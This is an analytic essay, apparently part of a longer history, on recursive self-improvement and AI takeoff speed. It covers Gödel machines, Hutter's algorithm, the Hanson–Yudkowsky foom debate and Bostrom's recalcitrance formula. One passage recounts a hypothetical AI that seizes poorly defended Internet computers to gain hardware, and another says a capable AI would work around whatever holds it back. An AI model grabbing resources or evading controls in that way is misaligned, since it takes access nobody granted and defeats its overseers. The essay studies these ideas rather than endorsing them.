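| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 8.6 | 10 | 13 |
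| 2 | 7.0 | 12.2 | 20 | 14 |

At *W* = 1, starting slow beats optimising for a full year, but optimising for a little over three months beats both. The easiest speed-ups usually come first, so the early months of optimising are more valuable than this example suggests and the later months are less valuable.

In general, a team should keep optimising by hand as long as an hour of work saves more than an hour of running time before the handover. Savings after the handover don't count, provided the system can make them itself. Suppose one routine takes up 5% of the running time, and ten months, or about 7,300 hours, remain before the handover. Doubling the routine's speed would save about 180 hours, so it is worth a week of a programmer's time. If only 100 hours remain, the same change saves two and a half hours, and the programmer should leave it to the system.

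## 2003–2015: self-rewriting machines with proofs, and what the guarantees leave out

The arithmetic of a slow start is based on the assumption that a system's changes to itself are improvements. EURISKO's often weren't, and Lenat had to fix the problems they caused. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber, then at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, designed a program that would change its code only after proving mathematically that the change was worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had built mathematical statements that refer to their own provability.

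### How the machine decides to rewrite itself

The initial program has two parts. A problem solver does the machine's ordinary work, such as controlling a robot, and can be any existing method, however poor. A proof searcher runs alongside it and looks for useful changes to the whole program, including the searcher itself.

The searcher works from axioms, statements that it can use without proof. They cover

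- how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory
- what each action costs and which inputs count as rewards
- what the programmers know about the environment
- the rules of arithmetic and probability
- the program's own initial code
- the goal, typically to maximise expected reward over the rest of the machine's life.

A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, since some programs print out their own code. The machine then proceeds as follows:

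1. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. Their instructions allow them to add only axioms and valid consequences of earlier lines.
2. Such a program can also write a candidate rewrite of the machine's software.
3. The searcher checks whether the last line of the proof has the form

   expected reward if the machine switches at time *t* > expected reward if it keeps searching

4. If it does, and time *t* has not yet passed, the machine runs the rewrite, which can replace any of its software.

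The rule is strict because the right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of continuing to search. Suppose the current software is worth 100 units of future reward and a rewrite would bring 110, counting everything that follows from it. A greedy machine would switch. But if further searching would lead to a rewrite worth 150, even after subtracting the reward lost by waiting, the machine cannot prove that switching now is better. It switches only when the rewrite is worth more than anything the search would otherwise go on to find. Schmidhuber calls such a switch globally optimal.

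His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning they do not lead to a contradiction. They also have to be true. If a robot's axioms understate how fast its battery drains, it could prove that a long journey is worthwhile and then run out of power halfway.

The machine can even change its goal, but only if the change is better by the standard of the old goal. It also doesn't have to keep improving. If the best strategy is to press a lever as fast as possible forever, the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time.

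### Replacing a slow proof searcher

The Gödel machine is a formal version of the deferral argument. Schmidhuber wrote that its ability to refer to itself would "relieve us of much of the burden of careful algorithm design". In one of his examples, programmers give the machine a poor but working method and leave the proof searcher to find a better one. In another, a machine with a lifetime of 100 years spends ten of them building faster hardware.

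The searcher can speed itself up too. The machine only has to show that making a change is worth more than not making it, without calculating the change's exact value. Schmidhuber thought it might be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines would save more time than the brief installation would take.

The first such proof has to come from the original searcher, which works in phases. Phase *i* has a budget of up to 2^*i* steps, and each proof-writing program gets a share that depends on its length. In the simplest version, each extra bit halves the share. Schmidhuber proved that this method takes at most a constant multiple of the time the best proof-writing program would need, but the constant can be huge. If that program is 50 bits long and needs 1,000 steps, it doesn't get them until phase 60, which can take 2^60 steps, or more than 36 years at a billion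 steps a second. If the program were ten bits longer, it wouldn't get them until phase 70, which could take about 37,000 years.

Later proofs may come faster because the searcher can reuse techniques that have already worked. But global optimality concerns only the quality of a switch, not how long the machine takes to make it, so a machine that never found a proof would not violate the theorem. Programmers could in effect optimise the first version by hand by supplying useful theorems as axioms, which the initial searcher would then not have to prove. Schmidhuber ended his paper by asking which theorems they should supply.

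### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Schmidhuber was building on work by a colleague at IDSIA. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, started from a correct program that might be slow. His algorithm divides its time between three jobs:

- It spends 10% going through all possible proofs, shortest first, to find programs that provably give the same answers within a known time limit.
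- It spends 10% calculating those time limits for the input it has to deal with.
- It spends 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far, beginning with the original.

For any program *p* that such a proof covers, the total time on an input *x* is at most

5 · t(x) + d · (time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

where *t*(*x*) is the proven time limit for *p*, and *d* and *c* are the same for every input. Hutter's example is multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers, which takes about 2*n*³ steps by the standard method. Nobody knew whether a method taking about *n*² log *n* steps existed. If it does, and has a suitable proof, Hutter's algorithm will come within a factor of five of it on large enough tables without anyone having to discover it.

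The difficulty is the size of *c*. In Hutter's formula, if the proof is *l* bits long, *c* is 40 · 2^(*l* + 1) steps multiplied by a term that grows as *l*². The next table assumes that this term is exactly *l*² and that the computer performs 10^18 steps a second, about as fast as the largest supercomputers.

| Length of proof (bits) | Time represented by *c* |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 4 minutes |
| 60 | 4 days |
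| 70 | 15 years |
| 80 | 20,000 years |
| 100 | 32 billion years |

A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, which is very little room for a proof.

### A guarantee that holds and does not help

Suppose someone has a program that takes *n*³ steps, and an undiscovered program does the same job in *n*². The proof that the two are equivalent is 100 bits long, and the search finds nothing else first. The middle term of Hutter's bound is small enough here to leave out.

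| Size of input, *n* | Old program | Undiscovered program | Hutter's algorithm, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^6 | 1 second | a millionth of a second | 5 seconds |
| 10^9 | 32 years | 1 second | 158 years |
| 10^12 | 32 billion years | 12 days | 32 billion years |
| 10^13 | 32 trillion years | 3.2 years | 32 billion years |

In the last row, Hutter's algorithm is a thousand times faster than the old program but still takes more than twice the age of the universe. On any job short enough for a person to wait for, it just runs the old program, up to five times more slowly.

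Hutter acknowledged this, calling his estimates of the constants "tremendous" and warning that the usual notation for running times, which omits constants, can be "severely misleading". But the proof search does not depend on the input, so the algorithm can save its progress and needs to do the search only once. This fits the deferral argument, in which a large initial loss is followed by a lasting gain, but here the initial loss is too large to be practical.

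The table describes a blind search, which tries every possibility in order, so faster hardware would hardly help. A better way of finding proofs could help far more, and Hutter suggested that cleverer theorem provers could reduce the constants.

Chedid's *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) offered a version without the additive constant. The claimed running time is at most *t*(*x*) multiplied by a factor that grows only as *l*², where *l* is the length of the proof in bits. But the calculation assumes that the search ends within *t*(*x*) steps. The algorithm does not examine an *l*-bit proof until its step limit reaches 2^*l*, which is about 10^30 for a 100-bit proof, so the search time still grows exponentially with *l*.

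Schmidhuber's main criticism of Hutter's algorithm was that its proof searcher is fixed, so it can never remove its own slowdown, which he put at typically far more than a factor of 10^1000. A Gödel machine can, in principle, remove this slowdown by rewriting its searcher, but it still has to find the first proof using a searcher with a similar problem. Its advantage therefore begins only after the slowest part of the search.

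### Useful changes without a proof

Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must skip any rewrite whose benefit is true but unprovable from its axioms. It also misses rewrites whose proofs are too long for its time or memory. Schmidhuber answered that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either".

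People do adopt changes without proof, though. A chess programmer can try a new rule in 10,000 games and keep it if the program wins more often. A Gödel machine can use results like these, since it can record what it observes as a theorem and reason about probabilities. But its axioms must already specify how the test games relate to future ones, which is manageable for chess but much harder for a robot in a city.

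Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, cites Rice's theorem as another obstacle. The theorem implies that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being very intelligent. Schmidhuber had already replied that this does not prevent proofs about particular programs, and that a machine with a finite life deals with only a finite number of events. He was right that the theorem leaves room for self-improvement, because the machine can ignore the programs it cannot evaluate, although it will miss any good ones among them.

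### Proving that the next version is sound

Hutter's algorithm is correct, but he reported that this cannot be proved within the proof system the algorithm uses. Such a proof would show that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The algorithm searches for programs that are provably equivalent to the original, so its search would never find the algorithm itself.

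Yampolskiy raises the same kind of problem for self-improving software, citing Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent mathematical system cannot assert that everything it proves is true. A new proof searcher is valuable mainly for the later rewrites it will find. To count those as benefits, a Gödel machine seems to need assurance that the new searcher's theorems will be true. If both searchers use the same axioms, the machine cannot prove this. It could accept a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

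Schmidhuber argued that any proof that justifies a switch also covers all the later changes the switch leads to. This holds for any proof the machine finds, but it doesn't show that the machine can find one. Speeding up the problem solver is easier to justify, because the machine can show, without relying on future proofs, that the same answers will arrive sooner. So the logical limits interfere less with ordinary optimisation than with replacing the part that finds improvements, and the deferral argument depends on replacing that part.

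Yampolskiy also describes a "procrastination paradox", in which a system never makes a good change because making it later looks just as good. Schmidhuber's basic rule has this weakness because it requires switching to be strictly better than continuing. He also gave a version that requires switching only to be at least as good. Even under the basic rule, a machine with a limited life will usually lose something by waiting.

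### Programs that tested their changes

Schmidhuber's working programs relied on testing. His 1987 thesis applied genetic programming to itself, to breed better ways of breeding programs. In the 1990s he and his colleagues used a "success-story algorithm", which let a learning program modify itself and periodically undid any changes that had not led to faster rewards. The algorithm took account of long-term effects, so a change could survive by making later changes more useful. Schmidhuber reported that such learners solved a complex task while seeing only part of their surroundings. But past success does not ensure that a change is the best one available.

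In his shorter 2015 survey, Yampolskiy credited Schmidhuber with the first concrete algorithms for recursive self-improvement but wrote that no working software of that kind was known to exist. He judged searching all possible programs for a provable improvement "not computationally feasible in practice". The later Darwin Gödel Machine is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but uses testing instead of proof.

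### Yampolskiy's wider list of limits

Many of the arguments Yampolskiy collected apply whether or not a system uses proofs. Physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter can do, and some problems have no solution at any level of intelligence. He conceded that software is probably very far from the physical limits. A system that eventually reached those limits could still look superintelligent to people.

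Judging improvements is a more immediate difficulty. If one version is better at chess and another at poker, a system needs some way to decide which is more intelligent. It may also have to test for abilities beyond its own. This is sometimes possible because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A program that cannot factor a large number can still multiply two proposed factors to see if they are right, but general intelligence has no such simple check.

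Small errors could also build up. A bug that is harmless at first may pass every test and remain in later versions, until several such bugs together damage the system's ability to judge its own changes. Proofs offer protection against this, as long as the axioms describe the system correctly.

A system could also become too complex to understand itself. Yampolskiy points out that a squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain, and that understanding might become exponentially harder as a system grows. But a system doesn't have to understand all of itself at once. In Yudkowsky's 2002 design, the AI would begin with small components.

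Yampolskiy sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem but can rewrite itself into one that can. The rewriting is then a step in solving the problem, so the program could solve it all along, which contradicts the assumption. But this treats what a program can eventually do as something it can do now, as if a person who could learn French in two years could already translate a French letter.

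One of his own conjectures supports the deferral argument. He suggests that all self-improving systems aiming at superintelligence will converge on the same design, whatever they started from. Inefficient early code would then make no difference to the final result. The conjecture holds only if intelligence has an upper limit and there is a single most compact program that reaches it. Even if it is correct, two systems could arrive at that design centuries apart.

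### Mahoney's model of self-improvement

Some of these arguments had come up on the SL4 mailing list. Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, asked whether anyone had a simulation in which simple agents raise their own intelligence without an outside test to guide them. He also asked why, if nobody did, people should believe that humans were about to manage it. In September he announced a small self-improving program of his own and a paper defining recursive self-improvement.

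As Yampolskiy describes it, the model gives every program's output a score. A self-improving program writes a successor that scores better, which writes another, and so on without end. Mahoney then asked how much these programs can grow in Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. To reproduce version *n*, you need only the first version, the number *n* and a short instruction to keep running the rewrites until version *n* appears. Writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, so a million rewrites add only about 20 bits, plus a small overhead. Yampolskiy concluded that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

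Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, objected that a program's code and its data are not really different, so "rewriting itself" is an illusion that gains at most a constant. Mahoney agreed in part, writing that under his definitions a program that rewrites itself is no different from a simple program that scores better when it has longer to run. He had hoped for a definition that excluded ordinary machine learning and evolution, and asked how to express it formally.

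Mahoney had also listed the claim that no machine can produce a machine more complex than itself. *Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) quotes a counterexample from Peter de Blanc, in which a machine copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in the copy. The series contains infinitely many different machines, but only finitely many can be as simple as the first or simpler, so at some point a machine must produce one more complex than itself. McCabe agreed but thought complexity was the wrong measure, since a billion PCs are hardly more complex than one but far more useful.

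Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Complexity and Intelligence*. Adding random bits to a mind would make it more complex but no cleverer. A 400-bit program might, after an immense amount of computing, simulate a universe containing whole civilisations of brilliant mathematicians. By this measure, their combined complexity would be 400 bits.

The measure also leaves out running time. *I had a kinda different take (copied from twitter)* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. A version that has played one game and a version that has played 10^20 have almost the same complexity, because their descriptions differ only in the number of games, but the second can play well immediately. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* adds that a program can improve by finding a provably faster program that does the same job, which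 is what Hutter's algorithm searches for. A program that takes a century to choose a move can have almost the same complexity as one that takes a second, so Mahoney's result doesn't limit how much speed a slow system can gain.

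## 2008–2014: the debate over whether returns on self-improvement diminish

In 2008, on their shared blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their argument of ten years earlier. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and replies. "Foom" was their word for an AI becoming, within weeks or hours, far more capable than anything else around.

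Hanson thought the next great innovation might make the world economy double every month or so, but he doubted that a single AI, or a small team with one, could reach that rate alone while everyone else stayed behind. That would require the AI's improvements to build on each other with little outside help, so much of the debate was about how much each improvement contributes to the next.

### Closing the loop

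Yudkowsky returned to the difference between improving something else and improving oneself. He argued that the two great optimisers so far, natural selection and the human brain, had stayed almost the same while their products accumulated. There were a few exceptions, such as the evolution of sex, which changed how natural selection works.

An AI that rewrites its own code would break this pattern. Suppose its programmers ask for a better way to store and retrieve memories. If the AI finds one, it can use the method in its own memory and bring a better mind to the next problem.

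Yudkowsky argued that roughly constant natural selection had improved brains at a steady or slightly rising rate, and that people with roughly constant brains had then made technology grow exponentially or faster. He concluded that an AI that used its improvements to improve itself further should speed up a great deal, unless it was too weak to find its next improvement, in which case it would stop. He wrote that progress "should either flatline or blow up", and that a slow takeoff would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns".

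He still doubted that simple equations could describe a real self-improving AI, but they do show how growth changes when gains in ability also improve the optimiser that produces them. In the table below, ability starts at 1 and initially grows by 0.02 a year. On the left, the optimiser never changes, while on the right it improves in proportion to the ability it has produced.

| Progress with an unchanging optimiser | Level after 45 years | Progress with the loop closed | Level after 45 years |
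| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slowing (grows like a square root) | 1.7 | Steady | 1.9 |
| Steady | 1.9 | Exponential | 2.5 |
| Exponential | 2.5 | Infinite after 50 years | 10 |

Closing the loop adds 1 to the feedback exponent *p*. If Yudkowsky read history correctly, the slowing case does not apply, and a self-improving AI would grow at least exponentially. But the equation does not support him, just as it does not support his 1998 claim that growth is "either flat or sharp", because every exponent from 0 to 1 gives gradual growth.

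Yudkowsky's case for a sudden leap therefore depended on things the equation leaves out. He expected progress to be uneven because some insights make many problems solvable at once, and he expected the closed loop to magnify that unevenness. The table also assumes that an optimiser twice as good works twice as fast. But his own rough guess about natural selection was that its speed might rise only with the logarithm of the population, so that each doubling of the population would add the same small amount.

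### Testing the theory on farming and industry

Hanson tested this account against history. If changes to the optimiser matter most, the largest accelerations in history should coincide with them. The last three big accelerations were the arrival of humans, farming and industry, which he judged to be about equally large. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and their writing did little to improve crops. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places before industry without having much effect. Hanson concluded that an AI with full power to change its own workings might still lack the wisdom to change them usefully.

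Yudkowsky replied that growth in population or output is a poor measure of how fast a process finds good designs. For example, a new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy to hunt 20% better may replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves overall. He had not meant his theory to yield such predictions, because it had too many unknowns.

Hanson asked what then justified Yudkowsky's confidence. Yudkowsky answered that a coarse prediction needs less data than a precise one. He could not forecast a doubling time, but he thought he could say whether returns would fall in "the narrow range that would permit a smooth soft takeoff". This defence works only if the range is narrow, and his historical argument had not established that.

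Hanson thought people should test new theories on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future. Yudkowsky asked which theory, tested before humans existed, would have predicted what humans did. Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence to find one. Requiring such tests guards against invented theories, but it can also rule out a correct theory of something new.

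### Tools that improve tools

Hanson's main example was an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks investors to fund a set of tools that are good for making better tools. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson pointed out that this kind of mutual improvement is common and usually runs out quickly. By his count, no more than three episodes in human history had lasted long enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

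The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of building better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. As in 1998, Hanson put more weight on the thousands of small insights that come from a large community of makers and users, and he did not think Engelbart had missed a few key ideas.

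Yudkowsky gave two reasons why Engelbart's loop was weak. First, the tools helped with typing and editing, while the difficult part of the work happened in people's heads. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work his tools could help with, an expected 20% gain would shrink to 2%. Yudkowsky thought the outcome would have been very different if every click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Second, the team got most of its technology from outside. If a group produces only 1% of the progress it uses, raising its own productivity by 50% speeds up its total progress by 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought an AI could escape both limits, because it could improve the thinking itself and do more and more of the research internally.

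Hanson asked whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at creating better computer tools. He also saw no reason to reserve the word "recursive" for changes to a mind's architecture, since many inventions had let people improve more kinds of things. Yudkowsky answered that the relevant gain is the part that goes into making further tools, and that most office work contributes nothing to that part.

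His explanation of Engelbart's failure also applies to a seed AI in its early stages, when its programmers still do most of the work of improving it. Doubling the AI's speed hardly matters until it does most of that work itself.

### What each side took from EURISKO

Yudkowsky called EURISKO "more recursive than either humans or natural selection", because it could change even the rules it used for changing rules. It still ran out of improvements, which he took as evidence that access to one's own code is not enough. EURISKO had changed itself either blindly or by simple procedures. It lacked insight, by which he meant abstract knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics.

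Hanson thought that anyone who admired EURISKO should take seriously the lesson its author, Lenat, drew from it. Lenat had decided that architecture was overrated and that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. He therefore set out to build Cyc, hoping it would eventually know enough to ask questions and read for itself. If Lenat was right, an AI would gain less from redesigning itself, because a better design would not supply the missing knowledge.

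Yudkowsky denied that Cyc contained any knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but he thought Cyc could do little more than some simple mathematics. Hanson replied that scrambling every word a person hears and speaks would also destroy that person's ability to converse.

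Even if knowledge is the bottleneck, it may not remain one. Entering facts by hand is slow, but an AI that could read well might take in a library quickly. Lenat's lesson therefore counts more against a sudden leap from a new architecture than against fast takeoff in general.

In a 2010 post that the book includes, Hanson compared minds to cities. He imagined geniuses who discover a mathematical theory of cities, build one far better than New York, and use the profits to take over the world. He wrote that nobody fears this, because cities work well mainly by getting many details right, and he expected minds to be similar. The comparison has a weakness, since programmers or an AI with a reliable test can copy software and try a thousand redesigns overnight, which nobody can do with a city.

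### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers called the disputed premise the proportionality thesis. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky quotes a later wording of the thesis, which says that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

Small departures from equal percentage gains make a large difference. Suppose the first AI designs one that is 10% more intelligent. If every later generation also gains 10%, the 73rd generation passes a thousand times the starting level. If each percentage gain is 1.1 times the one before, the 24th generation passes that level. If each is 0.9 times the one before, intelligence never exceeds 2.65 times the starting level. The thesis also leaves out how long each generation takes.

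*The Singularity* calls diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle" to the thesis, according to *Why AI may not foom*, an essay from around 2012. Chalmers replied that returns might well increase. He argued that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, but Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important.

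The example shows that a slightly better designer can produce something far more valuable. But the early computers were much less intelligent than Turing or anyone else. The thesis requires designers to produce minds better than their own, which no human had done.

### A doubling time of 55 years

*Why AI may not foom* puts dates on a simple exponential model. Suppose AI research began in 2000 and produces, in 2080, an AI as capable as all the world's AI researchers together. Its software is the result of 80 years of research, and it adds another year's worth every year. That is growth of 1.25% a year, at which software quality takes about 55 years to double. (The essay gives 58.)

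The author models diminishing returns by sorting possible improvements into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of the software. An AI that is twice as good works twice as fast, so the doubling time stays the same if each tier takes twice as much work as the last. If each tier takes three times as much work as the last, the first three doublings take 55, 83 and 124 years. If each takes only one and a half times as much, they take 55, 41 and 31 years, and the software's quality in the model becomes infinite after about 220 years.

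This forecast depends heavily on hardware. In the model, intelligence equals software quality multiplied by computing power, so the same AI on 10,000 times as much hardware would double its quality in two days. The author recognised the danger and recommended keeping the AI away from extra computers.

Yudkowsky had made sudden gains in hardware part of his case in 2008. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need 50 years to carry out its planned changes, but that then took over poorly defended computers on the Internet or rented a great many. He supposed that 10,000 times the computing power might speed up its progress only tenfold. That would cut the 50 years to five, still much longer than the weeks or hours of a foom, so the AI would need further gains from the changes themselves. The same tenfold speed-up would cut the essay's doubling time to five and a half years.

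One reader of the essay thought more hardware would help even less, for the same reason that it barely extends a blind search through programs. In the reader's example, an AI that could find the shortest route through 1,000 cities might manage only 1,001 with twice the hardware. The author replied that the AI would still solve the original problem twice as fast. Both are right. How much the hardware helps depends on whether the AI's next improvement takes more time or a harder kind of search.

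The same reader argued that software gains must run out. If a program already has 25% of the greatest possible efficiency, optimisation can double its efficiency only twice, though this limit does not apply to redesign.

The essay also cites a study of progress in compilers, which is relevant to plans to recover speed later. From about 1970 to 2001, all the research on optimising compilers made typical programs that work with whole numbers 3.3 times faster, and those that work with decimals 8.1 times faster. Those rates double speed every 18 and ten years respectively, far more slowly than chips improved. Removing a hundredfold slowdown through better compilers alone would take many decades at either rate.

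### Yudkowsky's three cases

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that no mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff. By 2013 he wanted people to write down their assumptions about what he called the returns on cognitive reinvestment as curves, and to say which curves they thought history had ruled out. The dispute was over how large these returns are, meaning how much extra thinking an AI gains by using some of its thinking to get a larger, faster or better-designed mind.

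He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Fermi's team raised it to 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until they shut it down after 28 minutes. But about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, and without them *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the neutrons released immediately had alone brought *k* to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast.

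The reactor shows that *k* alone does not determine the speed of a process, although Yudkowsky did not offer it as evidence about AI. An AI may be able to change its software in hours but have to wait years for new chips. It can grow at the pace of software if software changes alone keep *k* above 1, but if it also needs new chips, it can grow only as fast as factories produce them.

*Why AI may not foom* objects that ideas do not die out like neutrons. An AI that runs out of quick insights can fall back on a slower search and keep making progress. If so, a *k* below 1 for insights would mean slow improvement rather than none.

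Yudkowsky set out three cases:

- **A fizzle, with *k* below 1.** Returns rise only with the logarithm of the effort. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work gets back 6.908. If it reinvests that too, it gets 6.915, and after that almost nothing changes. A million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only slightly more than one.
- **A combustion, with *k* just above 1.** AI joins an economy that already grows exponentially. Growth speeds up gradually, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of it. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
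- **An explosion, with *k* well above 1.** An AI improves its own software, or gets more hardware, quickly enough that it doesn't have to wait for new factories.

He added that a capable AI would look for ways around whatever was holding it back, whereas a pile of uranium does not push out a control rod that someone has inserted. This is his best answer to objections about bottlenecks, but it applies only to bottlenecks that an AI could get around.

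### Brains, chess and chips

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it. Human brains are only about three times as large as those of a typical primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. If each gain in intelligence had required exponentially more effort, he argued, a blind search like natural selection would have slowed down long before it produced humans.

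*Why AI may not foom* gives a different explanation. Intelligence may depend on several factors multiplied together, such as the number of neurons, their speed, the calories available to run them and the brain's methods of thinking. Natural selection could improve all of these, and each gain would make the others more valuable. An AI confined to its existing hardware could improve only its methods. The essay also attributes much of the gap between people and chimpanzees to education, since hunter-gatherers built nothing like modern machines.

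Yudkowsky also devoted a section of his 2013 paper to a selection effect. Only a species whose evolution did not stall could study the question, so our own history would look like one of steady returns even if most lineages of clever animals had stalled. He also acknowledged that selection for intelligence may have become stronger over the last few million years, so steady progress could hide falling returns.

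The evidence from chess is mixed. In the 2008 debate, Michael Vassar observed that people's chess rankings rise roughly in line with the time they spend studying, whereas a search program needs exponentially more computing for the same rise. Yudkowsky explained that Deep Blue searched individual positions, while Kasparov used patterns that cover many positions at once. So returns depend on how a system thinks, and an AI might escape poor returns by redesigning its way of thinking rather than optimising the one it has. But human players also stop improving eventually, so good returns over one range do not show that returns will stay good beyond it.

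Yudkowsky's oldest example was Moore's law. He reasoned that if human researchers double chip speed every 18 months, and AI researchers run on those chips, the next doubling should take nine months, then four and a half, with infinitely many doublings within three years. By 2008 he found this argument "horrifyingly naive", though he still thought it would be odd for the trend to continue unchanged once computers did the research.

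Any fixed delay prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, as it does in Li and colleagues' model, but still allows a very fast takeoff. If building and testing each generation of chips always takes 1.8 months, a tenth of the original 18-month doubling time, no doubling can be shorter than that, but growth could still become almost ten times faster than before.

### Bostrom's ratio

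In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom put effort and difficulty into one formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that people and the system put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point after which the system does most of the improving.

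Suppose a team supplies 10 units of optimisation power and the system supplies as many units as its intelligence, *I*, which starts at 1. Recalcitrance starts at 10 in every case, so intelligence initially rises by 11/10, or 1.1, a year. The crossover, when the system supplies as much optimisation power as the team, comes when *I* reaches 10.

| Recalcitrance | Years to crossover (*I* = 10) | Years to *I* = 100 |
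| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls as ability rises (10/*I*) | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Stays at 10 | 6.0 | 23 |
| Rises with ability (10 · *I*) | 30 | 760 |

If slow code cuts the system's contribution to a tenth and recalcitrance stays constant, the system reaches 10 after 8.5 years instead of 6. This delay is small because the team does most of the work up to that point, but reaching 100 takes 68 years instead of 23. In this model, slow code does little harm early on and a great deal later, so the deferral argument works if someone speeds up the code before the system has to take over from the team. The model assumes that slow code never slows down the team, which is unrealistic if every test takes ten times as long.

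Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable. He argued that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, might be low near human level, for example if researchers had plenty of hardware and lacked only one key insight. But nobody can observe recalcitrance directly, so people can explain any rate of progress by assuming a recalcitrance that fits it. The formula therefore predicts nothing until someone measures recalcitrance independently. Still, it separates the effort put into improving a system from the difficulty of improving it, which people had not distinguished, and researchers have since tried to estimate the relation between research effort and progress from data.

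### What the participants have said since

Yudkowsky's side imagined an AI with code small and clear enough for the AI itself to understand. The systems that succeeded were large neural networks, which learn from data and work in ways that even their makers understand poorly. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares and Bensinger considered how this affected the argument. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky was a researcher.

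They conceded that MIRI had been slow to see how far deep learning might go. Soares recalled that in January 2015 he gave deep learning a 10% to 40% chance of leading all the way to general AI. They also wrote that people might "fumble their way" to very powerful AI before it did much self-improvement. If its mind was complicated and messy enough, such an AI might find it easier to invent dangerous technology than to understand itself.

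That is a serious problem for the deferral argument, which depends on the system understanding its own design well enough to fix it. Soares and Bensinger still thought it plausible that the first general AI would get a large boost from working on its own architecture.

They defended the older emphasis on recursive self-improvement as an argument against people who thought AI could never get far beyond humans. On that question, they thought events had gone further than Yudkowsky expected, citing AlphaZero and his remark that "reality held a more extreme position than I did on the Yudkowsky-Hanson spectrum". AlphaZero is good evidence that a program can quickly surpass human experts without learning from them, but weaker evidence about returns on self-modification, because people designed its learning method and the program never changed it.

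A commenter objected that Soares and Bensinger had played down the original plan of the Singularity Institute, MIRI's predecessor. The Institute had intended to build a seed AI, so recursive self-improvement was more than a way of winning arguments. Soares and Bensinger did write that seed AI had been Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning, but they gave it a smaller part in the story than the Institute's plans suggest.

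In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson still considered the foom scenario possible but overestimated, and observed that many people had moved away from it. He framed the question as one of "lumpiness", or how much of all progress comes in a few large steps. Citations to research papers are about equally lumpy in every field, and the most cited papers receive only a small share of the total. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives also rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a lump, but thought it was no bigger than others in 70 years of computing.

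Hanson concluded from this, and from his impression that experienced researchers did not think they were close to human-level AI, that it was probably at least a century away. Progress since then has been far faster than that forecast implied. But a long series of small improvements can also go quickly if enough people and computers work on them, so the faster progress does not show that he was wrong about lumpiness. He said his view of intelligence would change if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, and in particular evidence that human brains differ from those of other primates in some important feature of their architecture.

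## 2018–2026: estimating the returns from research data

*Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 essay by Christiano, argued for a gradual takeoff. Before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, he wrote, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that AI would already transform the world. Economic growth would then pass through 30% a year on its way from 3% to 3,000%. The obvious counterexample was the human brain, which is much like a chimpanzee's but has had far larger effects. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers try to make every version of an AI as useful as they can.

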